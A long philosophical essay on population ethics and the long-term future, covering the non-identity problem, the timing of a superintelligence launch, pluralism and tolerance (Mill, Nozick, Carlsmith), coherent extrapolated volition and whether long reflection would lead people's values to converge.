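Derek Parfit identified the main difficulty with this argument, the *non-identity problem*, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It arises whenever a choice that affects later generations also changes who is born, as in Shiller's pollution case. Parfit imagines two medical programmes, with enough money for only one. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that disables the child they are carrying, and treat those who have it. The second would test women before they conceive for a condition that causes the same disability but goes away within two months, and advise those who have it to wait. With either programme, a thousand more children a year would be born without the disability.

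The first programme makes a thousand particular children better off, but the second does not, because a woman who waits two months to conceive has a different child from the one she would otherwise have had. If only gains and losses to particular people counted, the children's welfare would give no reason to fund the second programme. Parfit thought the two were equally worthwhile, and most people would surely see a strong case for both.

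The problem is smaller if people stop dying. At ordinary lifespans, person-affecting reasons stop applying after a few generations, because by then nearly everyone's existence depends on earlier choices. In a future that keeps individual people, the same people are still there a million years later, and choices made now can be better or worse for them throughout that time. But newcomers' lives matter too, and the argument from loss gives no reason to prefer newcomers with wonderful lives to different newcomers with merely decent ones.

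### Two kinds of reason

Chappell rejects the narrow person-affecting view, on which the happiness of future lives gives us no reason to create them. He points out that this view would allow everyone alive to get sterilized and use up the planet's resources within their lifetimes, if they would enjoy this slightly more than the alternative. It also implies that a utopia that could have followed would be no better than a barren rock. But he also rejects the total view's claim that adding a happy life is as good as saving one, because resolving to have an extra child is no substitute for saving a child who is drowning.

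His hybrid view holds that we have strong *person-directed* reasons to care about people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, and weaker impersonal reasons to bring more good lives into existence. The weaker reasons can become very significant when enough is at stake. This view goes further than his earlier account of people's separate value, which affected what we should regret but not what we should choose.

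The hybrid view can explain why it would be a loss if everyone freely chose to die out. Chappell thinks the end of humanity is bad in the same way as a death, by comparison with the good lives that could have followed. On his view, a civilization that freely died out would wrong nobody, but the loss would still be enormous.

How well the view protects existing people depends on how much more they count than new people. Chappell does not give a figure. Suppose one unit of well-being for an existing person counts *w* times as much as a unit for someone new, and existing people have 10 units a year.

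| What could take one existing person's place | Keeping is better if *w* is above |
|---|---|
| One successor at 12 units | 1.2 |
| One successor at 40 units | 4 |
| A hundred successors at 12 units each | 120 |
| A million successors at 12 units each | 1.2 million |

Giving existing people even modest extra weight protects them from being replaced by slightly happier successors, the case where the total view looks least attractive. Protecting them from replacement by vast numbers of successors would take an enormous weight, and someone who accepted a weight of a million would care very little about creating good lives.

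Chappell can add rights to these reasons. He argues that valuing future people doesn't oblige anyone to have children, just as valuing patients with kidney failure doesn't oblige anyone to donate a kidney. If a dying patient has no claim on a stranger's kidney, a merely possible person can hardly have a claim on someone's life. Existing people could then refuse to die to make room for successors, even where the hybrid view ranks the future with those successors higher. But donating a kidney is admirable, and by the same reasoning it would be admirable to die to make room for a million happy successors. Someone who finds that conclusion repellent probably doesn't think the successors' lives count as a reason for the sacrifice.

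Parfit's medical programmes are also a problem for the hybrid view. Impersonal reasons support both programmes, but person-directed reasons support only the first, so the view implies that the first is clearly more worthwhile. Anyone who shares Parfit's judgment that the two are equally worthwhile has to reject the view or limit where person-directed reasons add weight.

One way to limit it is to distinguish losses from improvements. Suppose some resources could either double a happy man's happiness or allow an equally happy woman to exist. If she comes to exist and is glad to, it is far from obvious that he should have had the resources instead. The drowning child is different because she stands to lose her life. This suggests that our reasons to save existing people are much stronger than our reasons to make them even better off. If so, existing people in a rich civilization have a strong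 claim to go on living but a weaker claim to ever larger shares of its wealth.

### When concern for existing people favours risk

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that giving priority to existing people may be a reason to expose them to large risks. He considers when to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, if only the interests of people already alive count. Disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 of them every day. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it.

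In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. At 0.07% a year, this gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Where *x* is the chance of failure, launching increases life expectancy if

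(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

The two sides are equal when *x* is about 97.1%. At a 97% risk, each person has a 3% chance of 1,400 years, or 42 expected years, which is slightly more than 40. At a 98% risk, the launch gives only 28. The arithmetic is correct, and Bostrom concludes that launching increases life expectancy if the risk is below 97%.

He also gives a general formula. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of life. Launching is then better for existing people, in quality-adjusted years, if

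*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

The formula gives these limits for two possible life expectancies:

| Life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |

So the very high figure depends mostly on ending ageing. If people gained only twenty years, they should accept at most a one in three risk, unless life also became much better.

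People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Because people keep dying in the meantime, the best delay in the model that allows for this is usually at most a few years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. A delay is worth most when safety improves moderately slowly, since people don't need to wait long if it improves quickly and gain little by waiting if it barely improves. Giving future years less weight makes longer delays worthwhile when life afterwards is no better than before. Bostrom reports that even with such adjustments, existing people should often accept a high risk of catastrophe.

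An impersonal view can give a very different answer. Suppose that a long delay would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, but all eight billion people now alive would die before the launch. They would lose at most 1,360 years each, or about 1.1 × 10^13 years in total. If 10^16 people could still live on Earth, for eighty years each, the lower risk would add 8 × 10^15 expected years of life, over 700 times as much. Even a hybrid view that gave existing people a hundred times the weight would favour waiting. Bostrom notes that his earlier work showed how very long delays could be best from an impersonal perspective.

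The simple model also treats two different policies as equal. One exposes everyone to a 97% risk of death. The other uses a lottery to kill exactly 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years each. Each person has 42 expected years under either policy, so the model can't explain why the lottery would be monstrous. A defender could reply that the lottery's winners live at the expense of the losers, whereas nobody benefits from the deaths if a launch fails. This is a good reply, but it depends on how people may treat one another, which the sum of expected years leaves out. The 97% risk might also be worse in a way the model omits, because a failed launch would leave no one, while about 240 million people would survive the lottery and could have descendants.

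In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom's choice to count only existing people. He thinks the explicit restriction works as a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown reckless policies by saying he merely calculated what one perspective implies. Häggström thinks scholars are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if a catastrophe could prevent the later work from appearing.

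Häggström also argues that the paper misrepresents the people it does count. Most of its analysis concerns their well-being, not their preferences. Bostrom discusses concern for others only among people alive today, which leaves out Häggström's own concern for future generations. If ordinary people were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of a thousand years, Häggström expects that they would not name even 1% and would think the question was crazy. He cites no survey for this, but if he is even roughly right, a launch at a 90% risk would override the wishes of most existing people in order to raise their life expectancy.

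Häggström's most important objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. He does not require everyone's agreement, because that would amount to a complete ban. The surgery comparison supports him. A patient may reasonably choose an operation that will probably kill her, but a surgeon may not perform it without her consent, even if he has calculated that it increases her life expectancy.

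Bostrom presents the person-affecting perspective as only one of several, says that a single paper could not cover every consideration, and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. This is a fair answer to the complaint that he ignores future generations, provided nobody treats his results as a complete guide to policy. It doesn't answer the objection about consent, because the people who would have to consent are the existing people whose interests he set out to consider.

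## The case for a future of many people with their own values

If a decision needs people's consent, some of them may refuse. Billions of people with very long lives would disagree about risk, religion, art and how to bring up children. Someone can believe that some worlds are better than others and also think that the best ones contain people who differ. The disagreement can look like a flaw if there is one best way for the world to go, because most of these people are presumably wrong about it, and a wise civilization might try to persuade them all, as in the converging future.

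### Values for the world and values of the people in it

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about decision theory and AI, distinguishes two meanings of "values". *World-level values* are a standard for judging or steering how the whole world develops. *Personal values* are the aims of someone living in it. The two can be very different. For example, the organiser of a chess league wants honest, exciting games, while every player wants to win. The season can go exactly as the organiser hopes even though the players' aims conflict.

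Similarly, Nesov argues that a standard for the whole world can include the principle that people should keep their differing preferences, quarrel, make mistakes and even cause disasters. It can also include the principle that they belong in the world because they are already there. Someone designing a world from nothing might not create them, but Nesov thinks improving a world means starting from what it contains, not replacing it with whatever would have been best to create.

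*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay about a future under superintelligent AI, suggests that non-coercion could be one of the AI's aims. Existing things would then keep some autonomy "by virtue of already existing". The essay compares this to how humans might treat an intelligent octopus civilization. People probably wouldn't want to let one die out if they could save it safely and with few resources, though few feel any duty to create one.

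This resembles Cohen's conservatism, except that the bias towards existing things is part of the standard for the whole world and doesn't depend on anyone's attachments. Both views face the problem that malaria exists too, so existing can't be the whole reason for keeping something. Nebel's conditions would help, since people are worth caring about for their own sake and malaria is not.

The standard also has to specify that it protects individual people, not just humanity. A comment under the essay describes a stingy superintelligence that lets everyone die and later restarts humanity from genetic data and internet archives.

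Nesov's distinction shows that a single standard for the world is compatible with people who disagree. It doesn't show that anyone should adopt a standard that keeps such people, because "fill the universe with identical bliss" is also a single standard for the world.

### The comparison with physical law

Nesov argues that a world could follow one standard in every detail and still leave people free, because people already obey the laws of physics exactly and physics does not coerce them. A woman who decides to move to the coast makes that decision herself, even though every atom in her brain follows physical law.

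This is a good reply to the idea that complete order must rule out choice. But the laws of physics don't aim to have her live in any particular place, and a system that steers the world might. One such system might stop people from killing each other and otherwise leave them alone. Another might aim to have her live on the coast, and arrange her friendships and job offers until she chooses to go. Neither uses force. If she moved to the coast under the first system, she would have stayed inland had she weighed the reasons differently, but the second system would have kept rearranging her life until she moved.

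Only the first system is much like physics, so Nesov's comparison works for a standard that doesn't favour any of a person's options, at least in matters that mainly concern her. The converging future does favour one, so it would not be like physics even if it relied only on friendly persuasion.

### A fixed standard and changing people

Nesov also suggests that value drift in individuals might be good, even if the world-level standard should never drift. People who want something usually have a practical reason to keep wanting it. A woman who cares about clean rivers has reason to keep caring, because otherwise the rivers would have one less protector. But if the world-level standard already keeps the rivers clean, they will stay clean even if she loses interest and takes up astronomy instead.

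If the standard changes, nothing else can correct it. Some writers think uncontrolled drift would ruin the future, which would be a reason to hold something fixed, but on Nesov's picture this need not be any person's values. People could live through the long reflection and change during it, without anyone manipulating them into accepting its conclusions. The standard would only keep the overall pattern of change from descending into madness.

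This argument works for aims that someone else can take over, but less well for attachments. A father doesn't want to stop loving his daughter, even if other people would look after her just as well, and most people probably feel this way about some of their values. The keeping future could allow for both attitudes, since the father could make sure he went on loving his daughter and leave his taste in music to chance.

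### Mill on individuality

A civilization still needs a reason to choose a standard that lets people differ. John Stuart Mill gave several in the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that individuality is part of well-being.

Mill wanted "different experiments of living" partly because people are fallible and need to learn in practice which ways of life are worth adopting. This reason might not apply forever. Mill thought diversity of opinion was good until people became much better at seeing all sides of the truth, and he did not object to unity that came from the freest comparison of opposing views. A million years of open debate might produce such unity.

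Mill considered what would happen if there were nothing new to do. He thought people would still need to know why they did the old things, or they would do them "like cattle". He argued that even the best beliefs become mechanical without original people to keep the reasons for them alive. On this argument, a civilization that has finished learning would still have some use for dissenters, though good teachers might do the same job.

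Another reason is the value of choosing for oneself. Mill thought that judgment, like a muscle, grows only through use. He granted that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life might be guided along a good path and kept from harm, but asked what that person would be worth as a human being. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and even say prayers, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange men and women for them.

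That example does not rule out every kind of successor. Mill's machines only do the work they are given, but conscious successors might develop from within, as he thought people should. The example is a better objection to the converging future, where a process people cannot stop determines how they develop.

Mill also argued that different people need different lives. He compared a life to a coat, which fits only if it is made to measure or chosen from a whole warehouse, and he thought a life was harder to fit. This argument supports different lives more than different values, because people could still need different lives after they had all agreed about what is good. Two women might both prize knowledge and friendship, yet one might thrive in a laboratory and the other in a convent.

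Mill comes closest to the own-values claim when he says that a sensible person's way of arranging his life is best because it is "his own mode", even if it is not the best in itself. This is more plausible for choosing a spouse than for choosing a dentist, because most of us would mind if someone else picked our spouse, however well they did it, and few of us would mind about the dentist. Our deepest values seem more like the choice of a spouse.

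He also warned that people who have not seen differences for some time soon become unable to imagine them and see any deviation as monstrous. If he is right, the fact that everyone is content at the end of the converging future would be poor evidence that the process had gone well.

None of this supports the survival claim, because a series of short-lived generations could be as varied as Mill wished.

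### Nozick's many utopias

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick started from what people want and asked what the best imaginable world would be like. As Ralf Bader explains in *The framework for utopia*, in Nozick's model everyone can create a world, with inhabitants, by imagining it. The inhabitants have the same power, so they can leave for worlds of their own. A world is *stable* if nobody in it can imagine another stable world where they would rather live, and Nozick counted stable worlds as utopias.

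People with different standards will end up in different worlds. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) describes Nozick's view that people differ too much for any one community to be ideal for everyone.

People form communities, so Nozick proposed a framework that protects everyone's rights and lets people join whatever voluntary communities they choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* reports his later view that a society may enforce only an "ethics of respect", which consists of negative rights (rights against interference, such as the right not to be killed). As a standard for the whole world, this would require very little.

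In Nozick's model, nobody may specify the preferences of a world's inhabitants. Otherwise anyone could make a stable world by filling it with people who thought it was perfect. The converging future reaches agreement in much this way, by fitting the people to the ideal, so the fact that everyone is content to stay does not make it a utopia in Nozick's sense.

Bader points out that diversity has no value of its own in Nozick's theory. Many communities are better than one only because people want different things. If everyone wanted the same things, a single uniform community would be best. Nozick can therefore object to how the converging future produces agreement, but not to a world where people came to agree freely.

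Bader adds that in real life people may stay in a community because someone coerces them or because they would lose too much by leaving. Suppose a resident of one town gets 6 units of well-being a year. She would get 10 in another town, but she would lose 100 units, once, by moving. If she has twenty years to live, she would get only 80 extra units in the new town, less than she would lose by moving, so she stays. If she has a thousand years, she would get 4,000 extra units and should go. Nozick's framework might therefore work better in the keeping future than among people who die at eighty, provided the loss from leaving doesn't grow as fast as people's lifespans. That loss might grow if people had centuries of friendship to leave behind.

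Bader concludes that Nozick's arguments fail to justify a minimal state, one that does little more than protect people's rights. But the case for having many communities does not depend on the state being that small.

### Tolerance as one of our own values

People usually want freedom for themselves, but it is harder to see why someone with great power should give it to people whose values seem foolish. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this question in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024). Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips and would kill everyone for the raw materials. Carlsmith observes that someone who wanted only to fill the universe with pleasure would, given enough power, have the same reason to kill everyone. He hopes that better goals are not the only thing that separates humans from Clippy. Decent people also give some weight to what others want, simply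 because others want it.

On this account, tolerance is one of our own values and not merely a truce between people who can't defeat each other. Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their money on boxes of paperclips and stack them in their gardens. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, but by ordinary liberal standards it is none of their business. He calls preferences about what other people do with what is properly theirs *meddling preferences*.

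Theories that rank whole worlds tend to justify interfering in people's lives, because their rankings depend on how each person lives. Carlsmith notes that such a theory could rank worlds solely by whether people respect each other's boundaries, though he finds that few theories do. The world-level standard Nesov describes could include respect for boundaries.

Carlsmith doesn't think everyone's preferences deserve weight, and gives sadists as an example. He also says that if the paperclip sect came to control nearly all the universe's resources by fair means, the result would be a catastrophic waste, though very different from mass murder. His argument is persuasive about gardens. If tolerance is among the ideal values, imposing those values on everyone else violates one of them. This will not persuade someone who, after reflection, no longer cares about tolerance.

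Even a tolerant standard has to come from somebody. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis imagined a generation with the power to decide what all its descendants would value. He compared its members to poultry-keepers, who shape young birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. In a later essay, Carlsmith notes that even if everyone alive helped make that decision, they would be few compared with the people it affected.

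Carlsmith thinks pluralism in our own values helps with this worry but doesn't remove it. A standard that lets people differ leaves Lewis's later generations much more freedom than one that prescribes a way of life. It still settles some things for them, such as whether they may abolish the right to differ. Nesov wants the standard never to drift, but a civilization can't ensure that and also leave its descendants free to change the standard, so the best it can do is fix as little as possible.

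### What dividing territory cannot settle

People with different values can live together by giving each group its own space, and a civilization spread over many planets would have plenty. This works well when people mainly care about their own lives. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) describe one citizen who wants a nature reserve and another who wants a golf course just as much. If there is enough land, the state can give each of them a share without having to judge which desire matters more.

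Now suppose that Ines wants wild ecosystems kept as they are, while Tomas wants to end the suffering of the animals in them, and both care about every planet, not only the ones they control. If they divide 100 planets equally, Tomas still believes that something terrible is happening on Ines's fifty, and Ines mourns the ecosystems lost on Tomas's fifty.

Extra territory can even make things worse. If the civilization grows to 1,000 planets and divides them in the same way, Tomas will know of 500 planets full of suffering instead of 50. By contrast, the golfer and the nature lover would both be delighted to have ten times as much land.

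Ines might tell Tomas to concern himself with his own planets. Nozick argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that being affected by a decision doesn't give someone a right to a say in it. If four men propose to a woman, her answer matters greatly to all of them, but they don't get to vote on whom she marries. This is a good reply to someone who objects because a decision affects him, as a disappointed suitor might, but Tomas is objecting on behalf of the animals.

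If animals have a claim not to suffer, Ines may not do as she likes on her fifty planets, just as parents may not abuse a child in their own home. Carlsmith accepts that preventing serious harm can justify crossing a boundary, and he grants that liberalism is not a neutral way to settle disputes. Using the world-level standard to judge whether Tomas is meddling requires deciding how much animals count, which may be what he and Ines disagree about. They might compromise on wild animals that no longer feel severe pain, but Ines could reply that such a place would not really be wild.

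Children create a different problem. Suppose a strict religious community wants to raise its children in the faith and believes that leaving it is a disaster. If the community has full authority in its own territory, children who do not fit in may suffer without ever learning of another way to live. If the wider civilization insists that children learn about other communities and have a right to leave, many parents will live in fear of losing a child. Banning members of the community from having children would be even worse for them.

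Consent doesn't settle this case. According to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, people who choose to move to a private town, or later to remain there, have no right to a say in running it unless its owner's rules give them one. But a child never chose to move there, and if she stays as an adult, it may be only because her upbringing left her unable to imagine leaving. The community would then have given its inhabitants preferences that suit it, which Nozick's model forbids. Mill's argument has a similar gap, because it covers only people whose faculties are mature, and a bad enough upbringing can keep those faculties from maturing.

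The same conflict could arise over whether parents may have children without genetic or other enhancements. A civilization might come to see having unenhanced children as cruel, while some parents might see any ban as the end of their kind.

| Disagreement | Does dividing territory settle it? |
|---|---|
| Noisy towns or quiet ones | Yes, if people can afford to move |
| Golf course or nature reserve | Yes, if there is land for both |
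| Wild ecosystems or an end to animal suffering | No, both sides care about every planet |
| Strict or open upbringing | No, the child has not chosen a community |

The standard has to favor one side in both of the harder cases, and some people will hate the result. For children, the best rule seems to be a right to learn about other communities and to leave their own, because it gives them the same freedom their parents claim when they ask others not to interfere. In the keeping future, they would also have a very long time to use it. The dispute about ecosystems has no equally good solution.

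These conflicts do not make the converging future better for the people involved. If a process changed Tomas until he no longer minded animal suffering, he would stop complaining, but the animals would still suffer. He would presumably rather keep his values and lose the argument than be changed in this way.

### Copying and merging

A rule that protects separate people needs some way to tell them apart, which could be very hard with some possible AI systems. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar draw on Rawls's view that someone counts as a person in politics if they have a sense of justice and can form and pursue their own idea of a good life. They argue that an AI system could have both capacities without being conscious, though they don't think any existing system has them. Such a system might be able to split into any number of duplicates, merge them again, restore itself from an old copy and survive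 indefinitely.

This makes it unclear how to apply "one person, one vote." Suppose a town of 100 people opposes a plan by 60 to 40. If one supporter makes thirty copies of herself overnight, the plan passes by 70 to 60, and she can merge the copies back afterward. The town could prevent this by making them share a single vote, but that rule would be unfair to copies who led separate lives for a thousand years. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not say how many votes such a being should have, but they suspect that a society of humans and artificial persons would need new principles of justice.

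For the own-values claim, it may be more useful to ask whether one copy can change her mind without changing the others'. Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that where there is liberty, there are as many possible "independent centres of improvement" as there are individuals. Thirty copies that combine their memories and opinions every night are close to being one such centre. If they never do this, they start with the same values but can revise them separately, and after a century they may disagree about almost everything. Copies that combine once a decade fall in between. This test also gives a reason to count two identical lives as two, provided either person could have changed course alone.

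Merging reduces the number of such centres. Suppose ten billion people join into one mind that remembers all their lives and has as much well-being as all of them together. On the total view, this is no loss. It would also be permissible under Nozick's theory if everyone wanted to merge and nobody had tampered with their preferences.

Even if the original people survive inside the merged mind, some goods need more than one person. The merged mind would have nobody to forgive and no friend to surprise it. It could consider objections to its plans, but once it had decided, nobody would be left to disagree. Mill thought people usually notice their own faults and the strengths of others by seeing how others differ from them. The merged mind could compare its memories of ten billion characters, but none of them could reply.

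Someone who favours merging might say that it would create goods of its own, such as two people understanding each other completely, which no friends have ever done. That may be true, and a tolerant standard should let people find out. But they might find it hard to change their minds afterwards. A woman who regrets joining a community can leave it, but after a merger there may be no separate woman left to regret it. A civilization could guard against this by storing a copy of each person as she was before the merger and later asking the copy whether she wanted a separate life again.

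People's usefulness to one another might not be a reason for them to stay separate. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall Aristotle's remark that gods do not need to live in a city, and ask whether this could be true of artificial persons. A being that could fill every job with copies of itself might not need neighbours, and a merged mind might not either. If merging everyone would still be a loss, separate people must be valuable for their own sake, or make possible other things that are, such as friendship.

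If two people out of ten billion merge, the rest can still befriend and disagree with one another, but once the last two people merge, friendship and disagreement between people end. A world-level standard that counts these things as good would therefore give a reason to prevent the last merger, even though this would deny two people a choice that everyone else had.

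## Whether long reflection would endorse keeping people

A rule forbidding the last merger would have to come from people who had not finished thinking about mergers. If idealized values favour keeping individual people, a civilization that reflects well will keep them anyway, so nobody needs to insist on it now. If they do not, insisting on it now puts a hasty opinion above the better judgment that people would reach in time.

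An abolitionist in 1780 could have heard the same argument, that slavery will end anyway if careful thought condemns it, and that the abolitionist is mistaken if careful thought approves of it. But millions of people would live and die as slaves while others did the thinking. Likewise, insisting on keeping people is needless only if nobody replaces them before the reflection ends, and if the civilization then acts on the conclusion. The argument also assumes that idealized values give a single answer, and that this answer is better than people's present judgment.

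### Extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a way to act on idealized values without knowing in advance what they are. He was asking what goal the builders of a superintelligent AI should give it, given that their own moral opinions might be badly wrong. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B.

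He wanted the AI to start from the *coherent extrapolated volition* of humankind, which is what people would want under several conditions:

- They *knew more*. Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
- They *thought faster*. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might find a simpler way after another week of thought.
- They *were more the people they wished they were*. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified at himself if it faded. His volition does not include the murder.
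- They *had grown up farther together*. The AI should predict how people would develop in one another's company, not what each would become alone in a padded cell.
- Their wishes *converge* and *cohere*. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait. This is not a majority vote, since a strong and settled wish of 10% of people might counter a weak and confused preference of 60%.
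- They would endorse the method. A person's volition includes only the desires she would want it to include, and the procedure can rewrite or replace itself.

Yudkowsky expected some results of extrapolated volition to be shocking. He thought people might one day consider it a crime to send children to school. Extrapolated volition could therefore, in principle, oppose the survival of separate people. The procedure takes into account the wish of everyone alive to go on living, but that wish might not prevail.

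He also described how far an extrapolation has gone, which he called its *distance*. At a short distance, a person would readily accept the conclusion once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thought that such distant conclusions should count much less as reasons to do things than as reasons to prevent them. He imagined an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake. This may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Similarly, Marta, who enjoys her life, might come to favour her own replacement after a million years of thought, for reasons she cannot now follow. By Yudkowsky's rule, that would be a weak reason to replace her, but if she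 would instead come to be horrified at the idea, that would be a strong reason to keep her.

Yudkowsky soon had second thoughts about building this rule into the starting design. If large changes need broad agreement, people may never agree to relax that requirement, even when they should. He decided to include such rules at the start only if they did not make it too hard to adopt better ones.

He set a stricter standard for what people may do to each other. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, because people predict one another badly and are too fond of meddling in other people's lives for their own good. By that standard, nobody could justify replacing Marta over her objections by appealing to what she would think in a million years.

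### Which idealized self?

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) examines a theory that would explain why idealized values deserve such authority. According to *idealizing subjectivism*, something is valuable relative to a person because she would care about it after some process of idealization. People can therefore be wrong about what they should value. For example, a man may be devoted to a robot puppy because he thinks it is conscious, and would stop caring about its happiness if he knew it wasn't.

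It is hard to say which process of reflection counts. People have a jumble of beliefs, feelings and habits, which the process is supposed to turn into definite values. We can't test a process by checking whether it preserved someone's values, because on this theory her values are whatever the process produces. The test would make sense if people had a list of goals in their heads, because we could then imagine giving them more knowledge and intelligence while leaving the list alone.

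Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, in patterns that compute something Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says this something is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. He also says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith cannot tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has in effect become an alien.

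Ordinary experiences raise the same doubt. Suppose a novel that contains no false statements regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may regard it as brainwashing, but she would think it a revelation if she read it. It is unclear whether her idealized self should have read it.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a process and finds problems with all of them. We could choose one without consulting the person's attitudes, such as giving her full information, but information alone may not settle a conflict between two things she cares about. We could follow her actual attitudes, but she may have no view about whether to read the novel. Or we could follow her idealized attitudes, but this is circular, because we need a process to find out what those are.

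Suppose there are two ways to idealize Marta. In one, she thinks alone with a vastly enlarged mind and concludes that the boundaries between people are unimportant. In the other, she spends a thousand years among friends and concludes that few things matter more than those boundaries. If idealizing subjectivism is true and nothing in Marta's attitudes favours either process, then neither conclusion is her better judgment. Her idealized values then give no single answer, whereas the dilemma allowed only that they favour keeping people or that they don't.

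Carlsmith concludes that people cannot forever try to approximate the selves they would become, and have to create themselves, often in the present. They can still correct factual mistakes and choose to give great weight to what a wiser version of themselves would say. If Marta gives no such weight to her solitary self, she isn't overriding her better judgment. But this reply assumes that value depends on people's attitudes. If some moral facts don't depend on attitudes, Marta could be wrong, and a long reflection might show it.

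### Whether people would agree

MacAskill has hoped that people in a long reflection would converge on the correct moral view. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Moorhouse give reasons to doubt that most people with power would reach that view and act on it.

People today agree that health, wealth and autonomy are valuable, but those goods help with almost any aim. The agreement may end once technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims directly. For example, a life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might turn into undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences. Someone who thinks a good life consists in satisfying one's preferences might see little value in it.

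People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought's essay compares them to walkers who start from the same spot and are still close together after ten metres, which is little reason to expect them to be close after a hundred miles. In a simple model, two people each take *n* one-metre steps in random directions. The typical distance between them is √(2*n*) metres, or about 14 metres after 100 steps and 1,400 metres after a million. But if each step also brings both walkers 1% closer to some common point, the typical distance settles at about 10 metres, however long they walk. So people could reflect forever without their views moving ever further apart, provided something pulls those views toward a common point.

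MacAskill and Moorhouse think careful thinkers are more likely to converge if there is a moral truth they could discover. But that truth might seem so strange to most people that they would not want to act on it, or would prefer not to learn it. If there is no such truth, people would have to converge because of what they have in common, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is far too weak a basis for agreement. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would need to agree about which experiences are best, out of a vast range that nobody has yet had, and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

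The spread of liberal values over the last few centuries is weak evidence that reflection leads people toward the same values. Our values came from that history, so when we judge it by them, it seems to have gone in the right direction. The trend may also have depended on who won particular wars, or on the needs of industrial economies. And much of the progress against discrimination happened because the victims could protest. A civilization that responded only to protests might keep existing people whether or not it had good reason to, because existing people, unlike successors who are never created, can protest.

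People may also not want to follow their reflective selves. A man buying his wife a birthday present might suspect that after countless years of ethical thought he could no longer justify favouring her over strangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this suspicion would change how he spends the money. By the same reasoning, Marta can presumably keep her wish to live even if she suspects that long reflection would lead her to give it up.

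In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith calls the idea that human values would converge closely on reflection a "convenient" hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He is responding to Yudkowsky's fear that slightly wrong values, pursued with enormous power, would produce a nearly worthless future. If small differences between humans and AIs would ruin the future, it is unclear why small differences between humans would not. Values that agree in everyday cases can recommend very different things in extreme ones. For example, classical utilitarians agree about much of ordinary life with negative utilitarians, who care above all about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

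Someone who took this reasoning to its limit would trust nobody else with the future, nor even herself after a moving book had changed her values. Carlsmith does not hold this view, and thinks a great many people would do far better with the future than an AI that wanted only paperclips. But the reasoning is a warning to anyone who wants the future to match her present values exactly, because she could not accept a future that keeps individual people, including her, and leaves them free to change.

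If people still disagree after long reflection about whether to keep individuals, there will be no joint verdict to wait for. Those who come to think that separateness is unimportant could merge with one another without making everyone else join them. The groups might also trade with each other. People in such a civilization would already have their own values, and making those values uniform would take a further decision.

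### Drift or growth

Nesov thinks it is a loss if the future stops following present values, even if everyone alive then is content. He compares accepting changed values to accepting death. Because death has seemed almost impossible to avoid, people have persuaded themselves that it is desirable. In *value deathism*, they similarly come to think it is fine for their descendants to care about entirely different things, because this is so hard to prevent.

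Nesov argues that a gradual change of values is as great a loss as a sudden one if the end result is the same, even though the gradual change looks like ordinary history rather than a catastrophe. He grants that it may be impossible to prevent, but thinks it would be no less of a loss. He is concerned with what steers the future as a whole, so his argument is compatible with his suggestion that individuals could safely drift under a stable world-level standard.

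Large changes in values seem likely. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik imagines a scientifically minded mammal 50 million years ago that notices tails getting longer and predicts that the trend will continue forever. He thinks the growth of compassion in recent centuries may be an equally poor guide to the year 1,000,000. He also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that small risks add up when an AI repeatedly modifies itself. If each modification has an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting the AI's values, the chance that they remain intact is 37% after 1,000 modifications and less than 0.01% after 10,000.

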